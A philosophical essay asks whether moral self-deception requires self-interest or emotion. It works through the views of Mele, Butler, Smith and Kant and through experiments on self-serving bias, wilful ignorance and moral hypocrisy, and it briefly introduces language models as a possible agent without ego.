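# Whether moral self-deception requires ego or emotion

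## The question and the terms it needs

Moral self-deception occurs when people persuade themselves that what they want to do is right, or that what they did was not wrong, even though their evidence points the other way. The English clergyman Joseph Butler preached a sermon on it in 1726, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since then about how it works and what drives it. A common explanation is that it comes from self-love, or from feelings people want to escape, such as guilt and anxiety. If it always requires one of these, a being with no concern for itself and no feelings would be immune. Whether that is true depends on what self-deception is and what counts as a motive for it.

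Suppose an employee, Nora, returns from a work trip and claims a £60 dinner with an old school friend as a client meal. She has read the firm's rule against paying for private meals. As she fills in the form, she remembers the evenings she worked unpaid in the spring but not the two days off the firm gave her in return. She has a small doubt when she signs, but she lets it go. By then she sincerely believes that the firm owes her the money.

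Nora's thinking is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner has a motive to reach. Her appeal to the unpaid evenings is a rationalization, because it gives justifying reasons for something she had already decided on other grounds. The belief she ends with is self-deceived, meaning that it is false or unwarranted and that she holds it against her own evidence because a motive biased how she treated that evidence.

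### What self-deception is

The word "self-deception" suggests one person deceiving another, as when a swindler knows the truth and intends his customer to miss it. If Nora deceives herself in the same way, she must believe both that the firm owes her the money and that it does not, and she must carry out a plan to fool herself that she can see through because she made it. Philosophers call the first problem the static paradox and the second the dynamic paradox.

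A minority have concluded that nobody can literally deceive herself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). Others keep the swindler model and divide the person, either into parts of a mind or into earlier and later selves. With earlier and later selves, an official might destroy the records of her crime, plant false ones, forget having done so, and a year later sincerely believe she is innocent because of her own forgeries. That is coherent, but few cases look like it, and Nora's certainly doesn't. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that dividing the mind makes the self-deceiver the victim of something like multiple personality, and Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, considers this objection serious.

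Most philosophers now set a less demanding standard for self-deception. To be deceived can simply mean to be wrong, and a motive is enough to separate self-deception from an honest mistake, even if nobody planned the deception. Fewer philosophers now require two contradictory beliefs, as Lynch reports in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, although some still hold that the self-deceiver knows the truth deep down and only avoids thinking about it.

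The philosopher Alfred Mele has worked out the motive-based view in most detail. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, holds that a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if:

1. the belief is false;
2. a motive biases how she treats information that bears, or seems to bear, on whether it is true;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way, not through some freak chain of events;
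4. the information she has at the time supports the opposite belief better;
5. she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false;
6. she arrives at it by reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

These six conditions are jointly sufficient for self-deception, but a person can fail to meet one and still be self-deceived. Mele says this of the fourth. He imagines Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that the rumours of her candidate's sexism are untrue. She searches his voting record for signs of good character and asks his own staff about him. The evidence she gathers may well favour him, but she is still self-deceived because her hope determined where she looked.

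Mele requires a self-deceived belief to be false only because of what the word "deceived" means. Someone whose wishes lead her to an improbable belief that happens to be true has gone through the same process. This helps with moral beliefs, because people dispute which of them are true and some deny that any are. One can set that dispute aside and ask whether the evidence and standards Nora accepts warrant her belief.

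Mele added the last two conditions in answer to critics. Robert Audi and others had objected that a real self-deceiver shows some tension, such as a recurring doubt. Mele included conscious doubt for readers who require it, but maintained that people can deceive themselves without any unease. The condition about reflective reasoning comes from Dion Scott-Kakures, who gave the example of a hungry cat that hears a noise, takes it for food rattling into her bowl and runs towards it. Desire has biased her perception, but hardly anyone would call her self-deceived, because she does not see herself as following reasons. Nora does see herself that way, since she thinks she is working out what is fair, but she is mistaken about what is influencing her reasoning.

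Mele describes several ways a desire can bias the treatment of evidence without any plan to mislead, and all are easy to imagine in Nora's case. She may play down evidence against her, reading the rule on private meals as aimed at people who fiddle large sums. She may take unfavourable evidence as favourable, hearing her manager's "be sensible about expenses" as permission. She may focus on the unpaid evenings and give little thought to the days in lieu. If she asks anyone for advice, she may ask the colleague who pads his own claims rather than the accounts department. None of this requires her to think "this will help me believe it".

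Psychologists more often speak of motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. In her account, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find enough to support it. They search memory for helpful facts and rules, and they fail to notice that a different goal would have led them to different ones. A student who wants to believe that she will do well recalls her past successes more than her failures and then feels that her record alone justifies the belief.

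Motivated reasoning is broader than self-deception, since a person's evidence sometimes supports the conclusion she wants. Kunda defined motivated reasoning without mentioning the self or feelings, and she deliberately left open how a mind represents its motives.

### What it is not

If Nora had known that she was cheating and written "client meal" anyway, she would have been lying. Van Leeuwen illustrates the difference between lying and self-deception with a politician, Jeff, who attacks his opponent's school policy as harmful. Jeff is lying if he knows that the policy would help the schools, and self-deceived if he came to believe it was harmful because he wanted something to attack.

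Hypocrisy is a mismatch between the standard someone professes and the one he lives by. A head of accounts who lectures the staff on honest expense claims and pads his own is a hypocrite. He may know this and deceive only the staff, or he may have persuaded himself that his case is different, which makes him a self-deceiver too.

Wishful thinking is closer to self-deception. A new employee who has not seen the rules might assume, because it would suit her, that the firm pays for dinners with friends. Her wish produces the belief, but Van Leeuwen distinguishes this from self-deception because she has no strong evidence against it. The boundary is not sharp. If she kept her belief as hints that the firm is strict added up, she would at some point become a self-deceiver.

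In wilful ignorance, a person suspects an unwelcome truth, has good grounds for the suspicion, and avoids finding out. Lynch's example is a boss who presses his subordinates for results and makes it understood that if they break the law, he does not want to hear of it. Nora would be wilfully ignorant if she had guessed that the rules excluded her dinner and for that reason never opened them. She could be fully aware of doing this, whereas nobody can be fully aware of deceiving herself and still keep the belief. Lynch adds that the wilfully ignorant avoid the evidence, while self-deceivers have already met it and explain it away. Wilful ignorance falls outside the definition of self-deception, but it is no less serious. The philosopher Moody-Adams, quoted in Wieland's *Willful Ignorance* (2016), considers it the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices.

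Confabulation is a sincere but invented explanation of one's own behaviour. Neurologists see it in patients with amnesia or dementia, but healthy people also do it mildly, as Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* explains. Suppose Nora clicked "client meal" because it was the first item on the menu. Asked a week later, she says she had judged the dinner to be half business, and she believes it. She may only have wanted an answer. *Confabulation and conversation* (2017) traces the phenomenon to a general human "drive for causal understanding". This drive is a motive in a loose sense, but it isn't a directional goal in Kunda's sense because it favours no particular explanation. If Nora picked her answer because it made her look honest, her confabulation has become self-deception.

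An unmotivated error is a mistake produced by limited information, habit or faulty method, with no motive favouring the conclusion. For example, a colleague might claim expenses for a private dinner because he is reading last year's rules. Some unmotivated errors follow a pattern. People give too much weight to vivid information, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and look for confirming instances of any idea they are testing. Late nights at the office are more vivid than days off, so Nora might have overestimated what the firm owed her without any motive to do so.

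This possibility has caused psychologists a great deal of trouble. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret all the research on motivated reasoning without appealing to desire, by saying that people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Mele answers that desire and ordinary bias work together. A desire can make some facts more vivid or affect which idea a person tests first, and ordinary bias then leads her to the conclusion. Her judgment is motivated if she would have judged differently with the same information but without the desire. An experiment can check this by changing what people stand to gain while keeping the facts the same, but when one person looks back on a single decision, it is often impossible to tell.

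### What it is about, and what "ego" means

People deceive themselves about three kinds of moral matters. One is principles, meaning what is right or wrong in general. Nora might come to believe that taking money from a company is not really theft. John Stuart Mill thought that every moral code allows this kind of self-deception, because any workable rule needs exceptions and people can deceive themselves when deciding what those are. People can also change what they take a word to mean. Van Leeuwen describes people who do badly in history and then drop history from their idea of what an erudite person knows. People can narrow their idea of what honesty requires in the same way.

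Another subject of moral self-deception is the moral quality of a particular act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* retells the best-known case, W. K. Clifford's shipowner. He knows that his ship is in bad repair, but he stifles his doubts and sends it to sea with passengers aboard, and it sinks. Although his false belief is about the ship's condition rather than about morality, it is still moral self-deception because it keeps him from seeing that he is risking other people's lives. Much moral self-deception probably works like this, with the self-deceiver keeping the moral principle but changing their beliefs about the facts until the act no longer seems to fall under it.

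The remaining subject is one's reasons for acting. Kant worried about this above all, since he thought an act has moral worth only if a person does it from duty, and people readily mistake other motives for duty. A donor who gives for the applause can believe that he gives from duty, and the gift looks the same either way. Nora, similarly, would believe that she claimed the dinner out of fairness, to be even with colleagues who do the same. Confabulation is hardest to rule out here, because people can be wrong about their reasons without wanting to be, and nobody can inspect those reasons as they could inspect a ship's planks.

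"Ego" covers two different concerns. A person may care about her advantage, such as the £60 or, in the shipowner's case, the cost of repairs, or she may care about her self-image. The handbook chapter *Motivated Thinking* gives, as an example of a directional motive, the wish to see oneself as intelligent, caring and worthy. The two concerns usually occur together, as they do in Nora, who wants the money and also wants to be honest. But one can occur without the other, and a retired officer with nothing left to gain or lose may still need to believe that the orders he gave were justified.

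Emotional self-interest is the wish to gain a pleasant feeling or escape a painful one. Adam Smith did not separate it from self-image when he remarked how disagreeable it is to think ill of ourselves, and no doubt the two often coincide, but they are distinct. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Annette Barnes, a mother deceives herself into believing that her husband is not abusing their daughter, because she cannot bear the thought of what he would then be. Her self-image need not be involved, since the thought about her husband is painful enough. An emotion may even bias judgement without offering any relief. In twisted self-deception, for example, a jealous man reads betrayal into everything and ends up with a belief he wishes were false. "Emotion", as a candidate motive, therefore has to include both the wish for relief and this direct influence.

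### The argument

With these terms in place, the idea that a selfless and unfeeling agent would be immune can be set out as an argument:

1. Moral self-deception needs a motive that biases the treatment of evidence.
2. Only ego or emotion can be such a motive.
3. Some possible agents have neither ego nor emotion.
4. So those agents cannot deceive themselves about morality.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is hard to attack because it nearly repeats the definition. According to Van Leeuwen, one of the few points of consensus in the field is that a desire, an emotion or something similar drives self-deception.

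Premise 2 claims much more than that consensus does. Neither Mele's conditions nor Kunda's definition requires the motive to concern the self or carry any feeling. Betty's hope is about her candidate's character, which seems to be a motive about somebody else. A defender can reply that she has staked her own judgement on him, or that she would be miserable to learn the truth. That may be so, but the reply needs evidence in each case. A defender could also make premise 2 true by calling every goal an agent has "ego" because it is the agent's own. But then any agent that pursues anything would have an ego, so premise 3 would be much harder to satisfy and the conclusion would cover only agents that want nothing. The argument is interesting only if "ego" keeps its narrower meaning of concern for one's advantage or self-image.

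Premise 3 is about possible agents, so it does not require that any exist. Organisations might be real examples. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that NASA deceived itself before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It had strong incentives to regard the risk from the shuttle's O-ring seals as small, and its safety unit mishandled data that pointed to danger at certain temperatures, although some people inside NASA knew better. If NASA itself was the self-deceiver, then something with goals and evidence but no feelings of its own deceived itself, which would count against premise 2. The obvious reply is that people with careers and fears ran NASA, and their motives may fully explain the self-deception.

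Even if every premise holds, the conclusion rules out only moral error that has a motive. An agent with no ego or emotions could still be wrong about right and wrong because it had learned bad principles or heard only one side of a dispute.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a more recent candidate for such an agent, though it is disputed whether they have beliefs in the sense that self-deception requires. Developers build a language model in two main stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of mostly human-written text, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make answers with higher scores, or rewards, more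 likely. The training objective is the quantity that training tries to increase, such as this reward. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer.

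## Self-interest as the motive

The oldest explanation is that people misjudge right and wrong because they would lose something by accepting the truth. If Nora had concluded that the firm owed her nothing, she would have been £60 worse off. The classical versions of this view come from three eighteenth-century writers, none of whom was thinking mainly of a person who calculates what she will gain from a false belief.

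### Butler on David and Nathan

Butler built his sermon "Upon Self-Deceit", in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), around the story of King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and then had her husband Uriah killed. Nearly a year later, the prophet Nathan told David about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David was furious and said the rich man deserved to die. Nathan replied, "Thou art the man."

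Butler found it astonishing that David had apparently felt no remorse in all that time. David's moral principles were sound, since he condemned the rich man at once. He could not have persuaded himself that adultery and murder are innocent, because they are too plainly wrong. So he must have deceived himself about the circumstances of his own case, though the Bible does not record his excuses.

Butler traced such self-deceit to two sources, one of which is that we are too fond of ourselves. Some people focus so much on their own interest that they see only one side of a question, noticing the smallest point in their favour and missing the most obvious point against them. When they deliberate, they aim "to find out reasons to justify or palliate" what they do and to convince themselves with those reasons, so thinking longer does little to correct them.

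The other source is a particular passion or pursuit, such as ambition or greed. An ambitious man may judge fairly about everything else, including matters that affect him, and go wrong only where his ambition is involved. Butler thought that his honesty in those other matters was real, though onlookers take him for a complete hypocrite. A ruling passion can even affect how he judges other people, so that he approves of ambition in a man whose success he gains nothing from. Self-interest doesn't easily explain that approval, unless he is indirectly excusing himself.

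The motive in Butler's account is therefore partiality to oneself, sometimes concentrated in one passion. David planned Uriah's death coolly, but nothing in the story suggests that he planned to feel no guilt about it. Butler rejected the theory that all human motives are selfish, and he noted that people readily admit that friendship and family ties bias them. He thought self-regard was more dangerous because it is usually stronger.

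He also said to expect self-deceit where moral limits are indefinite. Theft and murder have fairly definite limits, but nobody can say exactly where strict justice ends and oppression begins, or how much charity a person owes. People have to set these limits for themselves, and they can easily set them where it suits them. Nora's firm has a definite rule about private meals, so to deceive herself she has to reinterpret the circumstances, as David did. If the rule had told her only to "spend reasonably", deceiving herself would have been much easier.

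### Smith on the moments before and after

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith distinguished two occasions on which people judge their own conduct. He thought that judging it properly means seeing it as an impartial spectator would, meaning an onlooker with no stake in the matter. Just before acting, people are too agitated to do this for more than a moment. They may try to imagine how things look to someone else, but their passions pull them back to their own position, where self-love makes everything look larger. Smith cited the French philosopher Malebranche's remark that the passions all justify themselves as long as we feel them.

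Once the passion cools after the act, a person could judge himself almost as fairly as a stranger would, but he now has a different reason not to. His opinion of his own character depends on how he judges his past conduct, and it is disagreeable to think ill of oneself, so he looks away from the damaging details. He may even try to stir up his old resentment to justify the act again, and so he goes on being unjust because he is "ashamed and afraid" to see that he was.

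Smith attributed both cases to self-love, but the motives differ. Before the act, a man wants something and his passion for it distorts his view. Afterwards he may have nothing left to gain, and he deceives himself to protect his self-image and avoid the pain of damaging it. Only the first motive is self-interest in the sense of wanting an advantage, and even there Smith described passion rather than calculation.

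Smith called self-deceit the source of half the disorders of human life. In *Self-Deceit and Moral Philosophy*, Fleischacker defends this claim against the objection that greed and cruelty are to blame, arguing that self-deceit lets people act on them. Few people set out to do something they recognise as greedy. They tell themselves, for example, that they deserve the money they are about to cheat their employer out of, which is almost exactly what Nora does. Fleischacker also reads Smith as holding that people cannot simply get rid of the distorting passions, because without passion they would not act at all.

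Smith's remedy was general rules, which people form largely by watching how others behave and noticing what disgusts them. A man in a rage may feel that his enemy's death would be small compensation for a slight, but he has seen other people's revenge and has already resolved never to take revenge himself. The rule helps him because he adopted it before he had a reason to want a different one.

### Kant on quibbling with duty

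Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), was worried about people who weaken their principles, rather than keeping them and making an exception of themselves as David did. People must do their duty with no promise of reward, while their needs and inclinations pull the other way and seem reasonable too. According to Kant, this produces a tendency to "ratiocinate", or quibble, against the strict laws of duty. People begin to doubt that the laws are valid, or at least that they are so strict, and adjust them to fit what they want. Nora would be doing this if she decided that rules about expenses do not really bind people who work unpaid overtime.

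Kant called this process a natural dialectic. *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic* treats it as his account of moral self-deception, in which people undermine their own ordinary grasp of morality. In *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)*, Sticker describes such rationalizing as a strategy for dealing with moral commands that can require great sacrifice. The motive is inclination, the whole range of a person's wants, which Kant grouped under happiness. This motive is closer to everyday self-interest than those in Butler's and Smith's accounts, but it does not require anyone to calculate gains and losses.

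A few pages later Kant argued that when a woman makes a great sacrifice and, after examining herself as strictly as she can, finds no motive except duty, a hidden impulse of self-love may still have been the real cause. He wrote that anyone who looks closely at people's aims keeps meeting "the dear self". Kant claimed only that we can never tell from experience whether anyone has acted from duty, though readers sometimes take him to mean that nobody ever does.

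Two motives in this example are easy to confuse. Self-love may have caused the woman's sacrifice, but she believes she acted from duty because she wants to flatter herself. The false belief protects her self-image and need not benefit her in any other way.

All three writers argued from scripture, introspection and general observation. These methods cannot separate the effect of a person's interests from the effects of everything else about her. An ambitious man may excuse ambition because it benefits him, or because he grew up among people who admired it, and that upbringing might also have made him ambitious. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to assign interests at random.

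### Two sides of one lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same case file for a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly made one participant the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other the defendant. Each participant privately predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then bargained over real money, and both sides lost some of it if they took too long or failed to agree.

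The researchers also varied whether people learned their roles before or after reading the file. In pairs who learned them before, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,500 higher, on average, than defendants did. In pairs who learned them after, the gap was about $6,900. Bargaining failed in 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles before reading and in 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

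The timing helps to distinguish bias from bluffing. A plaintiff who overstates her claim to get more money can do so no matter when she learns her role. All the pairs knew their roles and had the same sums at stake by the time they bargained. They differed in whether they had known their side while reading the file, so the stake must have affected how they read it. A reader who knows she is the plaintiff might dwell on the driver's mistakes and hurry past the motorcyclist's. If she does not know, she forms a view of the whole case first, and her interest has less effect on it later. Smith's general rules protect people from bias in much the same way.

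Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this experiment and related ones in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. They also report that impasses became rarer when researchers used techniques to reduce the bias, which would be surprising if the parties had only been bluffing. The bias does not seem limited to one group of participants. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave 468 law students a simulated injury case, write that earlier research had demonstrated self-serving judgments of fairness in lawyers and law students.

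However, the bias cost participants money, because they earned a small bonus for predicting the award accurately and lost money when bargaining failed. Someone coolly pursuing her own advantage would have asked for a lot but privately kept an accurate estimate. The participants' self-interest distorted their beliefs to their own disadvantage, which fits Butler's partiality much better than it fits calculation.

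It is less certain that any particular participant deceived herself. The file contained evidence for both sides, so a given plaintiff's estimate might have been reasonable, and she might have reached the same one as a neutral reader. But the sides were assigned at random, so the two groups should have agreed on average. They did not, so some participants must have believed things they would not have believed from the evidence alone.

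It is also unclear what biased the participants, because each received a financial stake and a role at the same time. Taking the plaintiff's point of view might bias even a reader who does not care about the money. Experiments on debaters and advocates with assigned sides bear on that possibility. The bias did not require guilt, since the participants had no past wrongdoing to excuse.

### Choosing not to know

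In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) used a dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how much money she and another participant receive. In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and give the other participant $1, or give each of them $5. About 74 per cent chose the equal split, which suggests that most people will give up a dollar to be fair.

In another version, the dictator could see that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but not what the other person would get. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both of them. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 per cent did not click. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, only about 38 per cent of dictators chose the equal split.

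So the chance to stay ignorant cut fair choices roughly in half, even though the dictator stood to gain only one dollar. Dana and colleagues concluded that much apparent generosity comes from a dislike of appearing unfair, either to oneself or to others, rather than from concern about what the other person gets. Generosity also fell in treatments where the other person could not be sure how the dictator's choice had led to the outcome, but a dictator who exploits someone else's uncertainty has no need to fool herself.

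Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the hidden-information game with a double-blind procedure, so that dictators had less reason to worry about what the experimenters would think of them. They also changed the design to rule out other explanations, and confirmed the original result. In later experiments of this kind, about half of participants typically declined the free information. Those who decline it choose the selfish option more often than those who look, though this may be partly because selfish people are less likely to look.

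This is strong evidence of wilful ignorance, but on its own it does not show self-deception. A dictator who leaves the button alone knows that she has an even chance of harming the other person and that she could find out whether she will. Butler described the same behaviour in people who are running through their fortunes. They know roughly that their affairs are in a bad state, so they never look at the accounts. When ruin comes they say, truthfully, that they had no idea they owed so much, but Butler observed that nobody accepts this as an excuse.

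To be self-deceived, the dictator would also have to believe something that her evidence does not support. She might tell herself that the $6 option probably hurt nobody, or that she would certainly have split the money equally if she had known. Some participants may well have thought so, but Dana and colleagues recorded what people chose, and choices alone cannot show what they believed. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* accordingly treats strategic ignorance and biased belief as different ways of making selfish conduct easier. Not clicking a button requires no support from peers, but the paper adds that a biased belief is much easier to keep up when all one's peers share it.

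### When self-interest informs moral belief

Some philosophers treat self-interest as a reason to distrust any moral belief it motivates. When well-off people say that morality does not require them to give away most of their money, David Enoch and others reply that the belief is suspiciously convenient. Smyth (2023), in *When does self-interest distort moral belief?*, attacks the general principle behind such replies. The principle is that a moral belief is less justified to the extent that a person holds it because she wants to protect or improve her own relative well-being, or that of her family, friends or class.

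His main counterexample is a woman who has long put up with a violent partner, partly because she half believes that a man has the right to control her. After a particularly bad attack, her urge to get away becomes overwhelming and she flees. Safe among friends, she thinks about her life and realises that he had no right to do this to her. She would not have reached that belief without a strong interest in her own safety, yet the belief is true and she seems to have formed it well.

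A defender of the principle might say that she is justified only once she derives her belief from an impartial rule, such as that nobody may abuse anyone. Smyth replies that until then she would have no justification for thinking that her partner had wronged her, which is very hard to accept. Similarly, he points out that the people who rose against slavery in the Haitian revolution were angry about what was being done to them, and did not first work out an impartial theory of rights.

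He adds that Aristotle, Mencius and many others understood right action as action that contributes to the agent's own flourishing. If any of them was correct, it would be strange if thinking about one's own flourishing always led to moral error. Even impartial concern for everyone may depend on earlier self-interest, because people seem to need a secure sense of their own worth before they can extend the same concern to strangers.

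Smyth accepts that self-interest often distorts moral belief, and he proposes that it does so when it serves as its own justification. On his account, a belief that supports giving someone an advantage over others is unjustified to the extent that he holds it because he enjoys that advantage or sees it within reach. A chief executive who thinks he deserves an enormous fortune mainly because he likes having it fails this test, as does a slave owner who believes in the justice of slavery because it makes him rich. The Haitian rebels pass because they were not trying to become masters themselves. A plaintiff in the lawsuit experiment who finds a large settlement fair because she would receive it fails for the same reason as the chief executive.

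The abused woman's wish to escape made her take seriously evidence she had been discounting for years. Because it did not make her mistreat the evidence, she is not a self-deceiver on the definition used here. Butler similarly wrote that regard for ourselves can lead us to examine our conduct more strictly. To show self-deception, one therefore has to find out both whether a person had a motive for a moral belief and how that motive affected their handling of the evidence.

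Smyth's test does not settle that. He considers enslaved people who sincerely believe that their enslavement is just, because opposing it would endanger them and their families. By his test, self-interest has not distorted this belief, because the belief supports the masters' advantage, while the enslaved gain safety. He suggests that the belief may instead be unjustified because they adopted it from the masters, who had no justification for it. But if an enslaved man's wish to stay safe leads him to play down what he knows about his own treatment, he is deceiving himself, whoever benefits from the belief.

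The experiments support the claim that self-interest can be enough to start moral self-deception. But participants in the lawsuit experiment may also have wanted to think of themselves as fair while they asked for more money, so concern for their self-image may have contributed to their self-deception.

These experiments do not show that self-interest is necessary, because they only compared stronger and weaker opportunities for it to operate. To show that it is necessary, researchers would have to remove every personal stake and find that the bias disappeared. Smith's man who stirs up his old resentment may have nothing left to gain except avoiding an unwelcome view of himself.

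## The wish to see oneself as good

The wish to see oneself as good is also a form of ego, but it can cost a person money. If Nora had decided that an honest employee pays for her own dinners, she would have kept her good opinion of herself and lost £60. The same wish may also help explain how she came to take the money, because she took it while still thinking of herself as honest.

Kenneth Lay, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, told CNN in 2004 that nothing was more important to him than his integrity. A court later convicted him of securities fraud. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, thinks he probably meant it. She argues that people need to see themselves positively, especially in moral terms, and that self-deception lets them do so when their conduct gives them little reason to.

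### How the wish could bias a judgement

Suppose a person wants to do something that her own standards forbid. As long as she sees this clearly, she must either give up the act or do it and think less of herself. But if she comes to believe that the act is permitted, she can do it and still think well of herself. She does not have to plan this, because her wish to do both can bias how she treats the evidence in the ways Mele describes.

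One of Moore's business students wrote in an essay that theft was wrong and that he would never steal. In the next paragraph he admitted that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, the student replied that taking the paper was not theft, because he wouldn't steal, and that he was getting one over on a greedy company. A newspaper costs very little, so he could easily have given up the habit, but admitting that he was a thief would have been much harder. He reasoned from his good opinion of himself to the conclusion that taking the paper was not theft.

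Other people change their principle rather than reclassify the act, as the student did. In a 1958 experiment that Moore describes, a researcher asked schoolchildren what they thought of cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. Those who cheated took a more lenient view of it afterwards. Psychologists often explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs.

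People can also go looking for the evidence they need. When private detectives working for Hewlett-Packard impersonated board members to get their phone records, senior officials repeatedly asked the legal department whether this was lawful. They stopped asking when they were told it was not technically illegal, and they gave that answer more weight than the earlier, hesitant advice.

In most of these cases the person also stood to gain from the act, so it is hard to tell how much the self-image contributed.

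### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues wanted to know whether people aim to be fair or only to appear fair. They left participants alone to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task was easy and earned a ticket in a raffle for $30, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The stranger would never learn that another participant had made the choice. In the first experiment in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the raffle task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that these participants rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who took the dull task averaged 8.4.

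Self-interest explains what most of these people did, and there is little sign that they deceived themselves about it. The result does rule out that they saw nothing wrong with taking the better task.

In the next experiment, the researchers told participants that most people thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and they left a coin in the room. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten got the raffle task. If all ten had followed a fair toss, the chance of at least nine getting that task would have been about 1 in 100, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. Nine of the ten who did not toss the coin also took the raffle task. But those who took it after a toss rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing.

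People who only wanted the raffle ticket had no need to flip the coin, and people who mainly wanted to be fair would have accepted the result. Batson called the remaining possibility moral hypocrisy, the aim of appearing moral without making the sacrifice that being moral requires. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) adds that fully achieving this aim requires self-deception, presumably because a person who knows she cheated does not appear moral to herself.

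In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways the participants might be deceiving themselves. The participants might misperceive what they had done, for example by losing track of which side of the coin stood for which task, or they might see what they had done but avoid comparing it with their standards.

To remove the first possibility, the researchers labelled the coin so that one side gave the good task to the participant and the other gave it to the stranger. The results hardly changed. In a later version, they secretly watched the participants to see who overruled the coin. Those who did rated their choice at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who took the good task without tossing. Even a toss they had ignored seemed to make people rate their choice more highly. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen therefore found no support for the idea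 that the higher ratings came only from people who had won the toss honestly.

However, a rating of 5.56 is only just above the middle of the scale. It suggests that the cheaters thought slightly less badly of their conduct, but it is little evidence that they had convinced themselves they were fair.

The researchers tested the second possibility with a mirror. Earlier studies had found that people cheat less in front of one, apparently because it draws their attention to themselves. When Batson's participants made their choice facing a mirror, the coin favoured them no more often than chance would predict. Among those who did not toss it, the share who took the good task fell to 62 per cent. If the cheats in the earlier experiments had compared their conduct with the standard and not cared, the mirror should have made little difference. Its effect suggests that they had avoided the comparison,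 although people in front of a mirror may also feel watched.

In a further condition, the researchers kept the mirror but did not mention the equal-chance standard beforehand. Some of the bias towards the good task returned, so the mirror alone did not make people fair. Four of the 14 participants in this group now said that giving oneself the good task was the most moral choice, and five said that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Batson and his colleagues concluded that people who cannot avoid the comparison will change the standard instead. This is much closer to moral self-deception than the coin results are, but the evidence comes from very few people.

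The first of two serious objections to Batson's interpretation is that participants may have been managing other people's impressions of them. When the researchers said that the stranger would learn how the participant had assigned the tasks, use of the coin rose from 50 to 80 per cent, but the division of the tasks stayed the same. In the basic version the stranger learned nothing, but participants still had to give their moral ratings to the experimenters. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* supports this objection with three studies, which had 256 participants in total. In a game about dividing money, people agreed to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. The paper takes this as evidence that hypocrites do not deceive themselves, since anyone who sincerely believed she was fair should have accepted a coin she could not fudge. People can prefer a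 coin they can fudge without admitting to themselves why, but the finding does make conscious hypocrisy more likely.

Sie objects that the participants may not have done anything wrong. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help somebody pick up spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. Either of them would feel awkward grabbing it, because they are plainly in the same position. But if one of them had been there alone and seen it first, she would not owe an equal chance to someone who arrived a moment later. Batson's participants were in an unclear position, since they had the choice and the other person was nowhere in sight. Sie thinks the experimenters, by raising the subject of fairness, led people to profess a principle that they do not follow in ordinary life and perhaps should not.

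If she is right, the four people who defended taking the good task may have had a reasonable view. The others may have deceived themselves about their motives. They had agreed that tossing a coin was the moral thing to do, so they needed to believe that they were acting on that principle. Sie thinks people deceive themselves in this way because they care a great deal about morality.

### Cheating only a little

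Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that people who want both the gains from cheating and a good opinion of themselves might cheat by an amount small enough to excuse. They called this self-concept maintenance. A person may keep her good opinion of herself because she isn't thinking about her moral standards when she cheats, or because she classifies what she does as something other than cheating, as Moore's student did with the newspapers. The theory predicts that a reminder of moral standards will reduce cheating, because it makes inattention harder.

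Their best-known experiment tested this prediction on 229 students. Some first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read at school. All of them then searched 20 small grids for pairs of numbers that added up to exactly ten. Two students, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half the students kept their worksheets and so could exaggerate undetected. Of these, the students who had listed books claimed 4.22 grids on average, and the students who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. Students who could cheat therefore appeared to do so modestly after listing books, but not at all after recalling the Commandments.

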